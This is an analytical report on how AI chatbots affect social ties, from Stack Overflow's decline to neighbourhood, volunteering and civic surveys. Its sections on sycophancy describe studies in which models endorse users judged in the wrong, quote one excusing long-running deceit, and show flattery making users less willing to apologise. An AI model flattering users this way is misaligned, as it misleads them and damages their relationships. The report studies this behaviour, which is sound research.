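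The monthly number of questions on Stack Overflow had nearly halved before ChatGPT existed, so AI didn't start the decline. Many users blame a culture that was harsh on beginners. PPC Land (2026) cites research on 968 posts by newcomers, 49% of which met obstacles such as closure, silence or unexplained negative votes. But the site still received more than 1.3 million questions in 2022, then 788,512 in 2023 and 108,981 in 2025. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. The harsh treatment of beginners may explain why people were so ready to leave once they had an alternative.

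The timing and pattern of the fall also suggest that AI caused much of it. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) used traffic to other popular websites to estimate how many visitors Stack Overflow would have had without ChatGPT. By March 2023, the site had about a million fewer visitors a day than that estimate, a drop of 12%. Questions fell most on topics with plenty of public code for AI to learn from, and newer users were the most likely to stop posting.

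Easy questions were the first to decline. Knowledge at Wharton reports that in the months after ChatGPT's release, posts on familiar topics fell by 13.4%, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of questions about the programming language Python that were basic fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years later, while the advanced share rose from 15% to 53.8%.

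The rising share of advanced questions can mislead because the total number of questions was collapsing. If those percentages held for the whole site, advanced questions fell from roughly 16,000 a month in late 2022 to about 2,200 three years later. People took most of their hard questions elsewhere too, but later than their easier ones. On a street, the equivalent would be neighbours who stop asking each other about bin days, then stop asking about damp ceilings a couple of years later.

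The people who answered questions left as well. *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (The News International, 2026) reports on a University of Auckland study that followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with the highest reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate. Someone who enjoys solving other people's problems has little reason to visit a site where few people post any. Neighbours who help with repairs might also lose the habit if fewer people ask them.

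A Stack Overflow executive, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), says critics mistake a change in how people get knowledge for the loss of that knowledge. This is a reasonable defence of an archive, but it doesn't apply to a relationship, which needs the two people to keep dealing with each other.

### Why Reddit didn't empty too

Burtch and colleagues found no such fall in programming communities on Reddit, a site of discussion forums. They attribute the difference to "social fabric", because Reddit's programmers also came for each other's company, while Stack Overflow was mainly for exchanging information. This fits the tie-upkeep model, in which people keep the ties they enjoy even after they stop relying on them for practical help. But the Reddit data end in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, and the study compared each forum with itself a year earlier, so long-running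 trends could have distorted the result.

A later and more careful study confirms that Reddit held up but weakens the explanation. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) compared 26 forums for practical advice on subjects such as law, money and computer faults with 90 hobby forums that AI could less easily replace. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts to the advice forums rose by about 5% relative to the hobby forums. The range of uncertainty includes no change but excludes a fall of more than 3.4%. This rules out a drop on Reddit anything like the 25% that del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) found on Stack Overflow in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*.

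If people stay on forums for the company, ChatGPT should have drawn users away from these advice forums, where most people want a fact from a stranger. Neither they nor the forums for grief and relationship trouble, where people want sympathy, showed a clear change. Ibrahim and Zaki couldn't tell whether ChatGPT made one kind do better than the other, because their trends had already been diverging.

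They measured that drift by running the same comparison at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT couldn't have had any effect. Forums for idle curiosity, such as one where people ask for simple explanations, lost 18% of their posts after its release. They had been shrinking at about that rate for at least five years, so the loss doesn't by itself show that people were using ChatGPT instead. Any study that counts how often people knock on neighbours' doors before and after they adopt AI will face the same problem.

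Six months was also early in the spread of AI. By 2024 and 2025, posting to the advice forums, relative to hobby forums, was 24% higher than in 2021 and 2022, but Google had made a licensing deal with Reddit in the meantime, and AI may have written some of the posts. Text-detection software suggested that the share of AI-written posts had grown only 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice forums than in the hobby ones. AI-written posts therefore seem unlikely to be hiding a large fall in human questions, though the software would miss some newer AI writing.

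Hardly any of the people who helped each other on Stack Overflow or Reddit were neighbours. A programmer who posted on Stack Overflow in 2014 may already have been avoiding the colleague at the next desk, and a tenant who asked Reddit about a leak had already decided not to ask the neighbour upstairs. When people like these switch to AI, they give up a stranger's help, but their local ties don't change. AI would do more damage to local ties among people who never took to online forums and still ask the person next door.

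## How agreeable AI advice changes what people expect of friends

An AI adviser could weaken a friendship even if the two friends spend as much time together as before. Suppose a man has fallen out with his brother and describes the argument to a chatbot, which keeps track of every detail and tells him his anger makes sense. That evening he tells the same story to a friend from the next street, who mixes up the brothers' wives, glances at the football and asks whether the brother has a point. The friend is behaving as he always has, but he may now seem slow and critical compared with the chatbot.

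A sycophantic AI affirms users' views and choices whether or not they deserve it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 widely used models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Other Reddit users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but on average the models endorsed the posters' actions in 51% of cases. In one example from Stanford (2026), someone had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

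### After a single conversation

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,075 American adults to test how agreeable AI replies affect people's view of their friends. They instructed the same underlying model to behave in different ways. The sycophantic version supported whatever the user thought, while the neutral version offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. The model then edited each neutral reply to remove any affirming language.

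They report most results as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages in SDs.

In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how important four kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral AI and rated the support they got.

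| Kind of support | Wanted more from close others than from AI (*d*) | Sycophantic AI rated above neutral AI (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation, recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty (confidence about what to do next) | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information (practical advice, new perspectives) | −0.04 (may be chance) | 0.07 (may be chance) |

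People looked to friends and family mainly for understanding and appreciation, and the sycophantic AI was better than the neutral one at providing both. It was not clearly better at providing information, so agreeableness probably matters little when people ask practical questions.

In the third study, 592 people named the person they would normally confide in, talked to one of the two AIs, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood (*d* = 0.18). In a random pairing of one person from each group, the one from the sycophantic group would expect more effort only about 55% of the time.

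They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the situation enough (*d* = 0.26). This may matter more, because someone who feels that way might not raise the subject, even with a friend who is easy to talk to. Both effects were slightly larger when the confidant was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner. But these were predictions, and nobody checked whether the conversations took place.

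### Three weeks of advice

In the fourth study, a three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to the sycophantic AI, the neutral AI, a challenging AI that questioned their views, or no AI. The three AI groups had four conversations a week about personal matters such as relationships and habits. By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. Their preference for people over AI was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than the neutral group's (*d* = 0.19).

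They were also less satisfied with their social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (*d* = 0.20, p = 0.02). But they spent about as much time with other people (*d* = −0.03, p = 0.72), so the trial provides no evidence that sycophantic AI reduces contact. By a rough calculation from the group sizes, though, the trial could easily have missed a small reduction of 0.15 SD, which is about as large as the rise in contact that Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI.

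The sycophantic group felt about as understood by other people as the neutral group did, but the gap between other people and the AI was smaller. The neutral group felt more understood by others than by the AI by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. In a statistical analysis, this narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. This fits the idea that friends suffer by comparison with the chatbot. However, the study didn't randomly assign how understood people felt, so the narrower gap may not have caused the lower satisfaction. Someone whose friends had let them down that week might report both.

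A separate experiment with 1,099 people tested whether the AI instead turned them against those they had quarrelled with. One conversation with the sycophantic AI didn't make them blame the other person more or see that person's side less.

The advice itself could also have caused the harm. The study used topics in which the user was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. The sycophantic AI gave more self-centred advice than the others, and its users were more inclined to act on it. Someone who ends a friendship with a chatbot's encouragement may well enjoy their social life less that week, regardless of what they now expect of friends in general.

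### Neutral AI is not the same as no AI

Satisfaction averaged 5.51 among people who used the sycophantic AI and 5.70 among those who used the neutral AI, but the published figures don't show what it would have been without any chatbot. If it would have been 5.70, the sycophantic AI lowered satisfaction. If it would have been 5.51, the sycophantic AI had no effect and the neutral AI raised satisfaction, perhaps because friends seem warm next to a chatbot that never takes your side.

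A comparison with the no-AI group could have settled this, but its members answered only the first and last surveys, and the satisfaction question seems to have been in the weekly ones. The article's main text gives no satisfaction score for them. The deactivation trial is only suggestive, because people who gave up AI became slightly more satisfied with their social contact but also had more of it.

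The effect could also be larger than measured, because there was no comparison with people who used no chatbot. Even a neutral chatbot lets someone talk a problem through, so its users may already feel less need to tell a friend.

### Given the choice

In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they most wanted to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting users pick a chatbot's style is therefore unlikely to protect their friendships, although a preference after three exchanges might not last a month.

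People seem to want only so much agreement. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that people enjoyed an ordinary chatbot more than one instructed to be more sycophantic, and thought it more useful. Perhaps people want more agreement than a neutral AI gives them, but no more than they already get from ordinary chatbots.

### Who apologises after a quarrel

A chatbot that takes the user's side in a quarrel could also prevent a reconciliation. This threatens ties between neighbours more directly, because neighbours argue about noise and parking even if they don't confide in each other.

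Cheng and colleagues tested how agreeable AI advice affects the way people handle conflicts, in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got the endorsement felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute, with willingness to make amends 28% lower in one and 21% lower in the other. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those with the endorsing AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

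These figures overstate the harm of flattery, because the comparison was with an AI that told people they were wrong. That AI may have prompted apologies that people would not otherwise have made, which could explain part of the gap. The researchers had no neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), based on research with young American adults, one man said he had apologised after an AI judged him in the wrong. At other times, an AI's agreement made him surer of himself.

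Conlon and Schwardmann asked 1,500 people which way they were leaning on decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with someone else, then had them decide with or without AI advice. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's side than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chatbot than without it. A more sycophantic version brought their choices together less, but didn't clearly push them further apart than having no chatbot.

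Users seem to have learned useful information despite the flattery, which is reassuring about advice in general but less so about advice on quarrels. A chatbot can give users facts about investments that they didn't know, but when two neighbours argue over a fence, it usually has only one neighbour's account.

### Whether disappointment would loosen ties

In the model of a single tie, help substitution reduces everyday help (h) and mainly threatens ties with useful acquaintances. Disappointment with friends would reduce enjoyment (e), and expecting to have to explain more to them would raise upkeep (c). Agreeable AI advice could therefore weaken friendships that help substitution does not affect.

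The measured effect is too small to end many friendships. The gap between 5.51 and 5.70 is about 3%. In an invented friendship with e = 9, h = 2 and pd = 2, the tie is worth 13 and takes 10 in effort to maintain. A 3% fall in enjoyment lowers its value by about 0.3, so the friends would still maintain it. Only friendships that were already barely worth the effort would lapse.

The effect could grow over a longer period. During the trial, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic AI even though, unlike many commercial chatbots, it kept no memory of earlier conversations. But people may also get used to constant agreement and stop being impressed by it. The three-week trial was too short to tell. It also had people discuss personal dilemmas with a chatbot four times a week, which is far more often than most people do.

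People are probably unlikely to become disappointed with acquaintances in this way. Few expect a neighbour to understand their marriage, so a brief chat with one doesn't compete with a chatbot as a long talk with a close friend might. The effects were no larger among people with weaker social networks, so there is no sign that isolated people are more easily put off their friends.

Cheng worries, according to Stanford, that people will get worse at handling uncomfortable situations because AI makes friction so easy to avoid. None of these experiments measured social skills. If Cheng is right, the loss could matter to a residents' association, whose members have to keep attending meetings after disagreeing about issues such as drainage.

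### Less flattering chatbots

Warning people about AI flattery doesn't seem to be enough to counter its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic AI about a real conflict. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted it slightly less than people who saw no banner, but they felt about as much in the right and were no more willing to make amends.

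Developers can make models less sycophantic. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships, where users often argued back and Claude had only the user's side of the story. It then trained newer models on invented examples of such conversations. To test them, Anthropic had models continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. On relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Claude graded the replies, and Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy.

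A less sycophantic chatbot would probably do less harm in quarrels, and it needn't be cold. In one of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people's desire to make amends depended on whether the reply endorsed their behaviour, while a warm, humanlike tone made no clear difference. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) also showed that a model can engage more receptively with a user's view without deferring to it more. For example, a chatbot could acknowledge that a neighbour's drum practice is maddening and still suggest that the user apologise for the note they left about it.

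Such a chatbot might still make friends seem disappointing. Satisfaction fell more the closer the AI came to making users feel as understood as other people did, and a kind, attentive chatbot might do that while disagreeing with them. In their discussion of the three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that remembers everything about its users could make them feel understood with little effort, even if it never flatters them.

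## Neighbourhood contact and civic participation

Long before chatbots existed, researchers were tracking how often people talk to neighbours, attend services and join local associations, but they have seldom asked the same people about AI.

### Talking over the fence

*Strangers Next Door* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute's Survey Center on American Life, reports the results of the American Neighbor Survey of 5,357 adults in October 2025. Forty per cent talked to their neighbours at least a few times a week, compared with 59% in a 2012 Pew poll. The share fell from 51% to about 25% among young adults, but by only seven points, to 56%, among older people.

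The overall fall may be smaller than it looks, because the figures come from two different polls. The Pew poll was part of a study of how well polls represent the public, and the study found that people who agree to be polled are unusually active in their communities.

Official figures also suggest that the answers depend heavily on the survey. *Renewed Engagement in American Civic Life* (2024), from the federal volunteering agency AmeriCorps, uses a survey that the Census Bureau has run for the agency every two years since 2017. In 2023, about 70% of people had talked to or spent time with neighbours in the past year, and 57% of those, or about 40% of everyone, had done so at least once a month. The American Neighbor Survey found the same share talking to neighbours several times a week. Neighbours can't have started talking that much more often in two years. Respondents to one survey may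 count a brief exchange as talking while respondents to the other don't, and a difference like that could create or hide a 19-point decline.

The gap between young and old people is harder to explain by a change of method, which would probably have lowered the figures for both.

The official survey is a better guide to timing because it repeats the same questions. The share of people who talked to neighbours at all dropped between 2017 and 2019 and then stayed level. ChatGPT was released later, so it can't have caused that drop.

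### Favours and paid help

The Survey Center suggests several reasons for the decline in neighbourly contact but didn't test any of them. They include social media, children's travel sports and services such as Taskrabbit, through which people hire strangers for jobs such as assembling furniture. People could replace a neighbour's help by paying a stranger before they could turn to AI.

The U.S. Census Bureau (2024) reports that 54.2% of Americans helped or exchanged favours with neighbours in the year to September 2023, up from 51.7% in 2019. About one in ten did so at least a few times a week, much as in 2017. Favours should have become less common if paid services had replaced them.

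The examples of favours in these surveys are house-sitting, running errands, lending tools and minding children, none of which a chatbot can do. They don't include advice, so the official rate of favours might not change even if people stopped asking each other about boilers and parking fines. The surveys therefore give some reassurance about paid services but very little about AI assistants.

Many people still feel able to ask for practical help. In the American Neighbor Survey, 64% would be comfortable asking a neighbour to help move furniture, and 56% would leave a neighbour their spare keys. Only 36% of young adults would leave their keys, compared with 60% of people over 30.

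How often neighbours talk is a poor guide to what they would ask of each other. People in flats talk to their neighbours about as often as people in detached houses do, but only 41% of them would give a neighbour their keys, compared with 63% of people in detached houses. A technology could therefore affect whether a neighbour can get in during an emergency without changing how often neighbours talk.

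People also have conflicting expectations of their neighbours. Eighty-eight per cent want to live where people look out for each other, and 79% where people mind their own business. When asked what makes a good neighbour, about two thirds chose not getting too involved in others' affairs, and only a third chose helping without being asked. People who think it polite not to bother their neighbours may find a chatbot especially appealing.

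### Volunteers, members and meetings

Formal volunteering in America has partly recovered from the pandemic. In the official survey, the share of people who had volunteered through an organisation in the past year rose from about 23% in 2021 to 28% in 2023. A quarter belonged to an organisation such as a neighbourhood association, two points below the pre-pandemic level. The share who had taken action with neighbours to improve the community reached 22%, the highest since 2017.

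Gallup found a similar recovery, but NonProfit PRO's *Volunteerism Rebounds From Pandemic-Era Lows, Gallup Finds* reports that 63% of respondents had volunteered in the past year, more than twice the official figure. Here too, the direction of change within one survey is more informative than the level.

The British government's culture department (DCMS) surveyed people in England aged 16 and over for its *Community and Engagement Survey 2025/26* (2026), mostly between October 2025 and March 2026, when chatbots had already become common. Sixty-nine per cent chatted to neighbours at least once a month, the same as a year earlier. The share was 45% among people aged 16 to 24 and 85% among those aged 75 and over, an age gap similar to America's.

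DCMS also reports on formal volunteering, which is unpaid help to a group or club, and informal volunteering, which is unpaid help to someone who isn't a relative.

| Measure | Country | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped or exchanged favours with neighbours in the past year | US | 51.7% (2019) | 54.2% (2023) |
| Volunteered through an organisation in the past year | US | 30% (2017) | 28% (2023) |
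| Went to a public meeting in the past year | US | 10% (2019) | 9% (2023) |
| Contacted a public official in the past year | US | 10% (2019) | 9% (2023) |
| Formal volunteering at least monthly | England | 23% (2019/20) | 18% (2025/26) |
| Informal volunteering at least monthly | England | 33% (2020/21) | 25% (2025/26) |

Most of England's fall in formal volunteering came in the first year of the pandemic, when the monthly rate dropped from 23% to 17%. The rate was 16% in 2023/24 and has since risen slightly. The high figure for informal volunteering dates from the pandemic, when many people were shopping for someone who couldn't go out, so some decline was to be expected.

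Grotz (2025), in *Volunteering Levels in England remain at historic low*, argued that the fall in volunteering was part of a continuing trend and not just an interruption caused by COVID. The small rise in the following year's figures doesn't settle whether that is right, but it shows that volunteering can recover a little while chatbots spread.

The share of people in England who thought that locals pull together to improve the neighbourhood rose from 56% to 61% in a year, while the share who thought many of their neighbours could be trusted fell from 40% to 38%. Someone looking for an effect of AI could cite the first figure to argue that it strengthens local ties, or the second to argue that it weakens them.

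The 2025 wave of the US Civic Engagement and Volunteering Survey covers a period of much heavier AI use than the previous wave. Newsroom America's *Census Bureau and AmeriCorps Release 2025 Civic Engagement and Volunteering Survey* (2026) reports its release on 1 December 2026. A sharp fall in volunteering would still be hard to attribute to AI, because the government also cut funding for AmeriCorps programmes in 2025.

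### Class and congregation

Americans with degrees have more neighbours to call on. In the American Neighbor Survey, 46% of graduates had worked with neighbours to fix a local problem in the past year, compared with 34% of people with no college education. Among parents, 56% of graduates would be comfortable asking a neighbour to mind their child in an emergency, compared with 39% of those without degrees.

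Part of the reason may be that graduates live near more places to meet. Among people with six or more cafés, parks, libraries and similar places within a 20-minute walk, 43% talk to neighbours at least a few times a week, compared with 27% of people with none. Some sociable people may also choose to live in such areas.

In England, class makes a large difference to formal volunteering but hardly any to informal help. Twenty-three per cent of people in managerial and professional jobs volunteer formally every month, about twice the share of people in routine and manual jobs (12%). In both the most and least deprived areas, 26% of people help others informally. People in poorer areas seem to help each other just as often but to have fewer people running groups. After a disaster, they could therefore have fewer people to argue with the council about rebuilding, even if neighbours still bring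 food.

Americans who regularly attend religious services also tend to have more contact with their neighbours. Nearly half (49%) of those who attend at least weekly talk to their neighbours several times a week, compared with 35% of those who seldom or never attend. Among adults under 30, the figures are 40% and 20%. Regular attenders are also more likely to work with neighbours on local problems (nearly three in ten do so in a year, compared with 16%).

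A congregation meets at a fixed time whether or not anyone needs advice that week, so AI assistants may threaten it less than they threaten ties built on occasional favours. But the survey can't show that attending services makes people neighbourly, because people who like joining things may also tend to be neighbourly.

### Whether AI users take part less

In one survey of 1,022 people in Hong Kong, those who used conversational AI had more social capital and took a greater part in civic life than those who didn't. The survey predates today's chatbots, and "conversational AI" then mostly meant voice assistants such as Siri.

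That is the opposite of what one would expect if AI weakened ties, but it isn't good evidence that AI strengthens them either. Educated people tend to try new technology sooner, and in many places they also volunteer more. Outgoing people hear about new gadgets from their friends and are more likely to join clubs. Age could push the result either way, depending on whether young adults in Hong Kong were more or less active than their parents. People also asked far less of voice assistants than they now ask of chatbots.

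In the United States, age differences alone could make chatbot use appear to reduce contact with neighbours. Two thirds of adults under 30 use chatbots, and about 25% of young adults talk regularly to their neighbours. Among people aged 65 and over, 23% use chatbots and 56% talk regularly to neighbours. In a sample of 100 people from each group, if chatbot use had no effect on this contact, about 33% of chatbot users would talk regularly to neighbours, compared with 47% of non-users. A survey that ignored age would therefore find a 14-point gap caused entirely by the age difference between users and non-users.

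### Politics with a chatbot

Studies of AI and politics don't always measure civic participation. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* describes a May 2026 poll of 1,892 people, weighted to match registered voters. Only 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, while 62% were likely to discuss them with friends, family or colleagues. So chatbots don't seem to have displaced political conversation on a large scale. But people can often discuss politics with friends or relatives who live elsewhere and still have no contact with their neighbours.

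Trust in officials is closer to linking ties. In *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, Slachmuijlder describes online discussions with 1,052 people in 68 countries, of whom 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to. But trust in a chatbot may have little to do with whether people contact officials. A resident who distrusts the council may write to it more often, perhaps with a chatbot's help. In the US, the share of people contacting officials has fallen steadily since 2017, so this decline also began before ChatGPT.

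### An older decline and a newer risk

None of this rules out some harm from AI since 2022. The American Neighbor Survey compares only 2012 and 2025, so it can't show when the fall took place. A modest effect would also be very hard to see in national figures.

In-person contact rose by 0.18 SD in the deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues. The trial didn't measure contact with neighbours, but if daily use reduces it by the same amount, the share of daily users who talk regularly to neighbours would fall from 40% to roughly 33%. Since only about a quarter of adults use chatbots daily, the national figure would drop by less than two points. The American Neighbor Survey might not detect a drop that small, because its margin of error is about 1.6 points in a single year and larger for comparisons between years.

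Chatbot use may also have grown faster since 2024 than Pew's figures suggest. In 2024, Pew asked people whether they had ever used a chatbot, but the newer question is whether they ever use them (Pew Research Center, *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, 2026). Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would have said yes in 2024 but might say no to the newer question.

The earlier decline could make any further loss more serious. A residents' association that needs five people to fill its committee can lose two of its 12 active members and carry on, but if it has already shrunk to six, losing two will close it. Similarly, losing a contact matters more to someone who has few neighbours to call on.

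However, there may be fewer weak ties left for AI to break. People have probably already let their least rewarding ties lapse, and those that survived smartphones and the pandemic may be the ones they enjoy or need most. The flat trend in America since 2019 and in England over the past year is consistent with this idea, but also with AI having no effect.

### The outcomes still missing

No published study appears to have measured whether users of today's chatbots volunteer less, go to fewer local meetings or religious services, do fewer favours for neighbours, or contact officials less often. Research on AI is growing fast, so one may exist. The national surveys can show whether these activities are rising or falling, but not whether AI users are the ones who changed.

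The questionnaire for *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), a study of attitudes to an AI tool for consulting residents, covers how often people use various technologies and whether they have joined community projects such as improving green spaces. Comparing the answers could show whether heavy users of these technologies take part less, but not why.

DCMS has added a question on whether people believe their neighbourhood would pull together in an emergency or disaster. Researchers could use it with a question on AI use to test whether heavy users have less faith in their neighbours. Most respondents would still be guessing about an event they have never lived through. Before the 1995 heat wave, residents of close-knit parts of Chicago might well have said that their neighbourhoods would pull together.

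## How AI could strengthen local ties or do their work in a disaster

AI could help a community through a disaster by bringing neighbours together beforehand or by doing some of their work during the disaster. Researchers have tested several tools that might bring people together, but have mostly measured loneliness, skills or opinions, and seldom how often people saw each other.

### Rehearsing a hard conversation

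A woman whose neighbour's extractor fan keeps her awake may put off complaining for months because she fears a row. She could practise the conversation with a chatbot playing the neighbour, and notice that she apologises four times before mentioning the fan.

*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) describes a trial of this kind of practice with more than 90 novice counsellors. All of them talked to simulated patients, and a randomly assigned group also got AI feedback on their replies. Random assignment makes it possible to measure what the feedback adds, but not whether practice is better than none, because everyone practised.

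Counsellors also differ from neighbours because they have to see their next client, while a neighbour can keep putting off a complaint. The woman bothered by her neighbour's noisy fan may feel so much better after rehearsing that she never speaks to him. An agreeable chatbot may also give way at the first polite request, which is poor preparation for a neighbour who wants to keep his fan on. A direct test would have half of a group of people with complaints about a neighbour rehearse, then count how many in each half had spoken to the neighbour a month later.

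### Robots for older people who live alone

An AI companion that got an older person to ring a friend or go to the shops could strengthen the ties that matter most in a heat wave. *Effect of social robots in reducing loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 73 lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone in or near Tokyo. For four weeks, one group had a small talking robot called BOCCO emo, which reminded them of daily tasks and put them in touch with human operators or their families.

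The main outcome was loneliness, followed by well-being, depression and how often people laughed. None of these measured how often they saw anyone. The robot worked partly as a telephone, with operators and relatives at the other end, and any benefit may have come from them.

The study's participants were probably not the most isolated people. According to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, the team recruited through flyers at community centres and local events and through referrals from welfare bodies. The team excluded people with cognitive or physical impairments, who are the most likely to need physical help to evacuate a building.

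*Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* looked at whether people's earlier social contact predicted who became less lonely, which could show whether such robots suit isolated people. But the analysis pooled all 67 people who eventually got a robot, so it had no comparison group. The team had chosen people because they were lonely, and people chosen for an extreme score tend to score closer to average the next time, even without a robot.

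A study described in *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* came closer to measuring contact. It compared 30 older people living alone who had an AI care robot for two months with 30 who didn't, and the robot group did better on social isolation as well as loneliness and depression. In interviews, users credited the robot's company, a restored routine and more self-confidence, but not other people. Still, routine and confidence could get someone out of the house, and in Chicago the habit of going out seems to have protected people. Another robot in the same review, Hyodol, showed no statistically significant benefit. Some people in London and Osaka who considered a third robot worried that it would replace human contact.

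*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pools eight studies with 611 participants, but their main outcomes were depression and loneliness rather than local ties. No study lasted longer than 12 weeks, and some tested computerised mental exercises instead of companions.

### Matching neighbours

The email list in Netville, a Toronto suburb, helped neighbours meet. An AI could go further by introducing residents who can help each other, such as one who mentions that he drives into town on Thursdays and another who mentions that her mother has a clinic appointment that day. Because the AI would do the asking, it may suit people who think it rude to bother their neighbours.

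This use of AI creates a favour, whereas help substitution removes one. But the most efficient match isn't always the best for local ties. Suppose the mother needs a lift every week for ten weeks. A tool that picks whoever is nearest and available might send ten different drivers, none of whom would know her well enough to think of her in a flood. A tool that sends the same driver each time may sometimes keep her waiting, but by the tenth week he knows which door is hers and that she can't manage the steps.

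The same conflict arises when volunteers turn up after a storm. Sending each one to the nearest blocked driveway clears the most driveways. If volunteers keep returning to the same street instead, they may clear fewer, but residents will have someone to ring when the insurance assessor doesn't show up. A trial would have to check who was still in touch months later, because counting completed jobs would miss this benefit.

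### Helping a group agree

Residents who like each other can still fail to agree. The best-known attempt to use AI to help people reach agreement is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues described in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants write down their opinions on a question. One language model drafts statements that might represent the whole group's views, and a second predicts how strongly each participant would endorse them. Participants then criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it.

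*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, a modest lead. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that groups became less divided, and that people liked the statements better after they were revised in response to criticism. The first drafts gave majority and minority views about their fair weight, while the revised ones leaned somewhat towards the minority. Tessler and colleagues thought the system was promising mainly because it could be quick, fair and usable by large numbers of people, and less because it might outperform a skilled mediator.

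Those results concern opinions, and people can agree on a statement without getting to know each other. Volpe argues that Habermas never meant discussion to aim at consensus, so a machine that searches for the most acceptable wording may miss the purpose of discussion. Oleart and Palomo Hernández also object that such tools take the politics out of disputes and bypass intermediaries. On a street, that intermediary might be the association's secretary, who hears everyone's complaints and knows whom to ring at the council.

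AI mediators still require people to take part. *Habermolt* (2026) treats this as a limitation, because participants must read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and it explores having AI representatives deliberate for them. That could give a carer with no free evenings a say. It could also produce a drainage plan that suits everyone on a street where no one has met. The plan needn't be worse, just as the road projects in Java didn't suffer when fewer villagers came to the meetings, but the neighbours would lose the other benefits of meeting in person.

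### Designs that send users back to people

A chatbot could also point its ordinary users towards other people. If someone asks about a damp ceiling, it might explain the likely causes and suggest telling the man upstairs, since the leak may be coming from his home. Brookings' *What happens when AI chatbots replace real human connection* calls for platforms that encourage offline relationships and prompt people to leave the AI, but it is an opinion piece and doesn't test the idea. Users might ignore the suggestion, just as warning labels did little to counter a chatbot's flattery.

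Limiting use has better evidence, but only when it means giving up AI entirely. In the deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI for two weeks saw more of others in person. A time limit is much milder. It might prevent late-night conversations with a companion, but it wouldn't affect someone who spends 90 seconds asking AI about a boiler instead of asking a neighbour. Most people in the trial used AI mainly for productivity, so their extra contact may not have come from giving up long sessions.

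Sharing conversations with an AI is a third option. It made office workers more willing to ask a colleague for feedback, but only in imagined scenarios.

Other trials varied the chatbot's manner and measured users' contact with other people, but neither a voice nor less flattery made a clear difference. So only going without AI seems to have raised actual contact, and companies have less reason to offer that than any of the other changes.

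### What companion laws require

Lawmakers have begun to regulate AI companions, mainly to prevent suicide and protect children. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that 12 US states had passed by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All 12 require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to refer users to help if they express suicidal thoughts.

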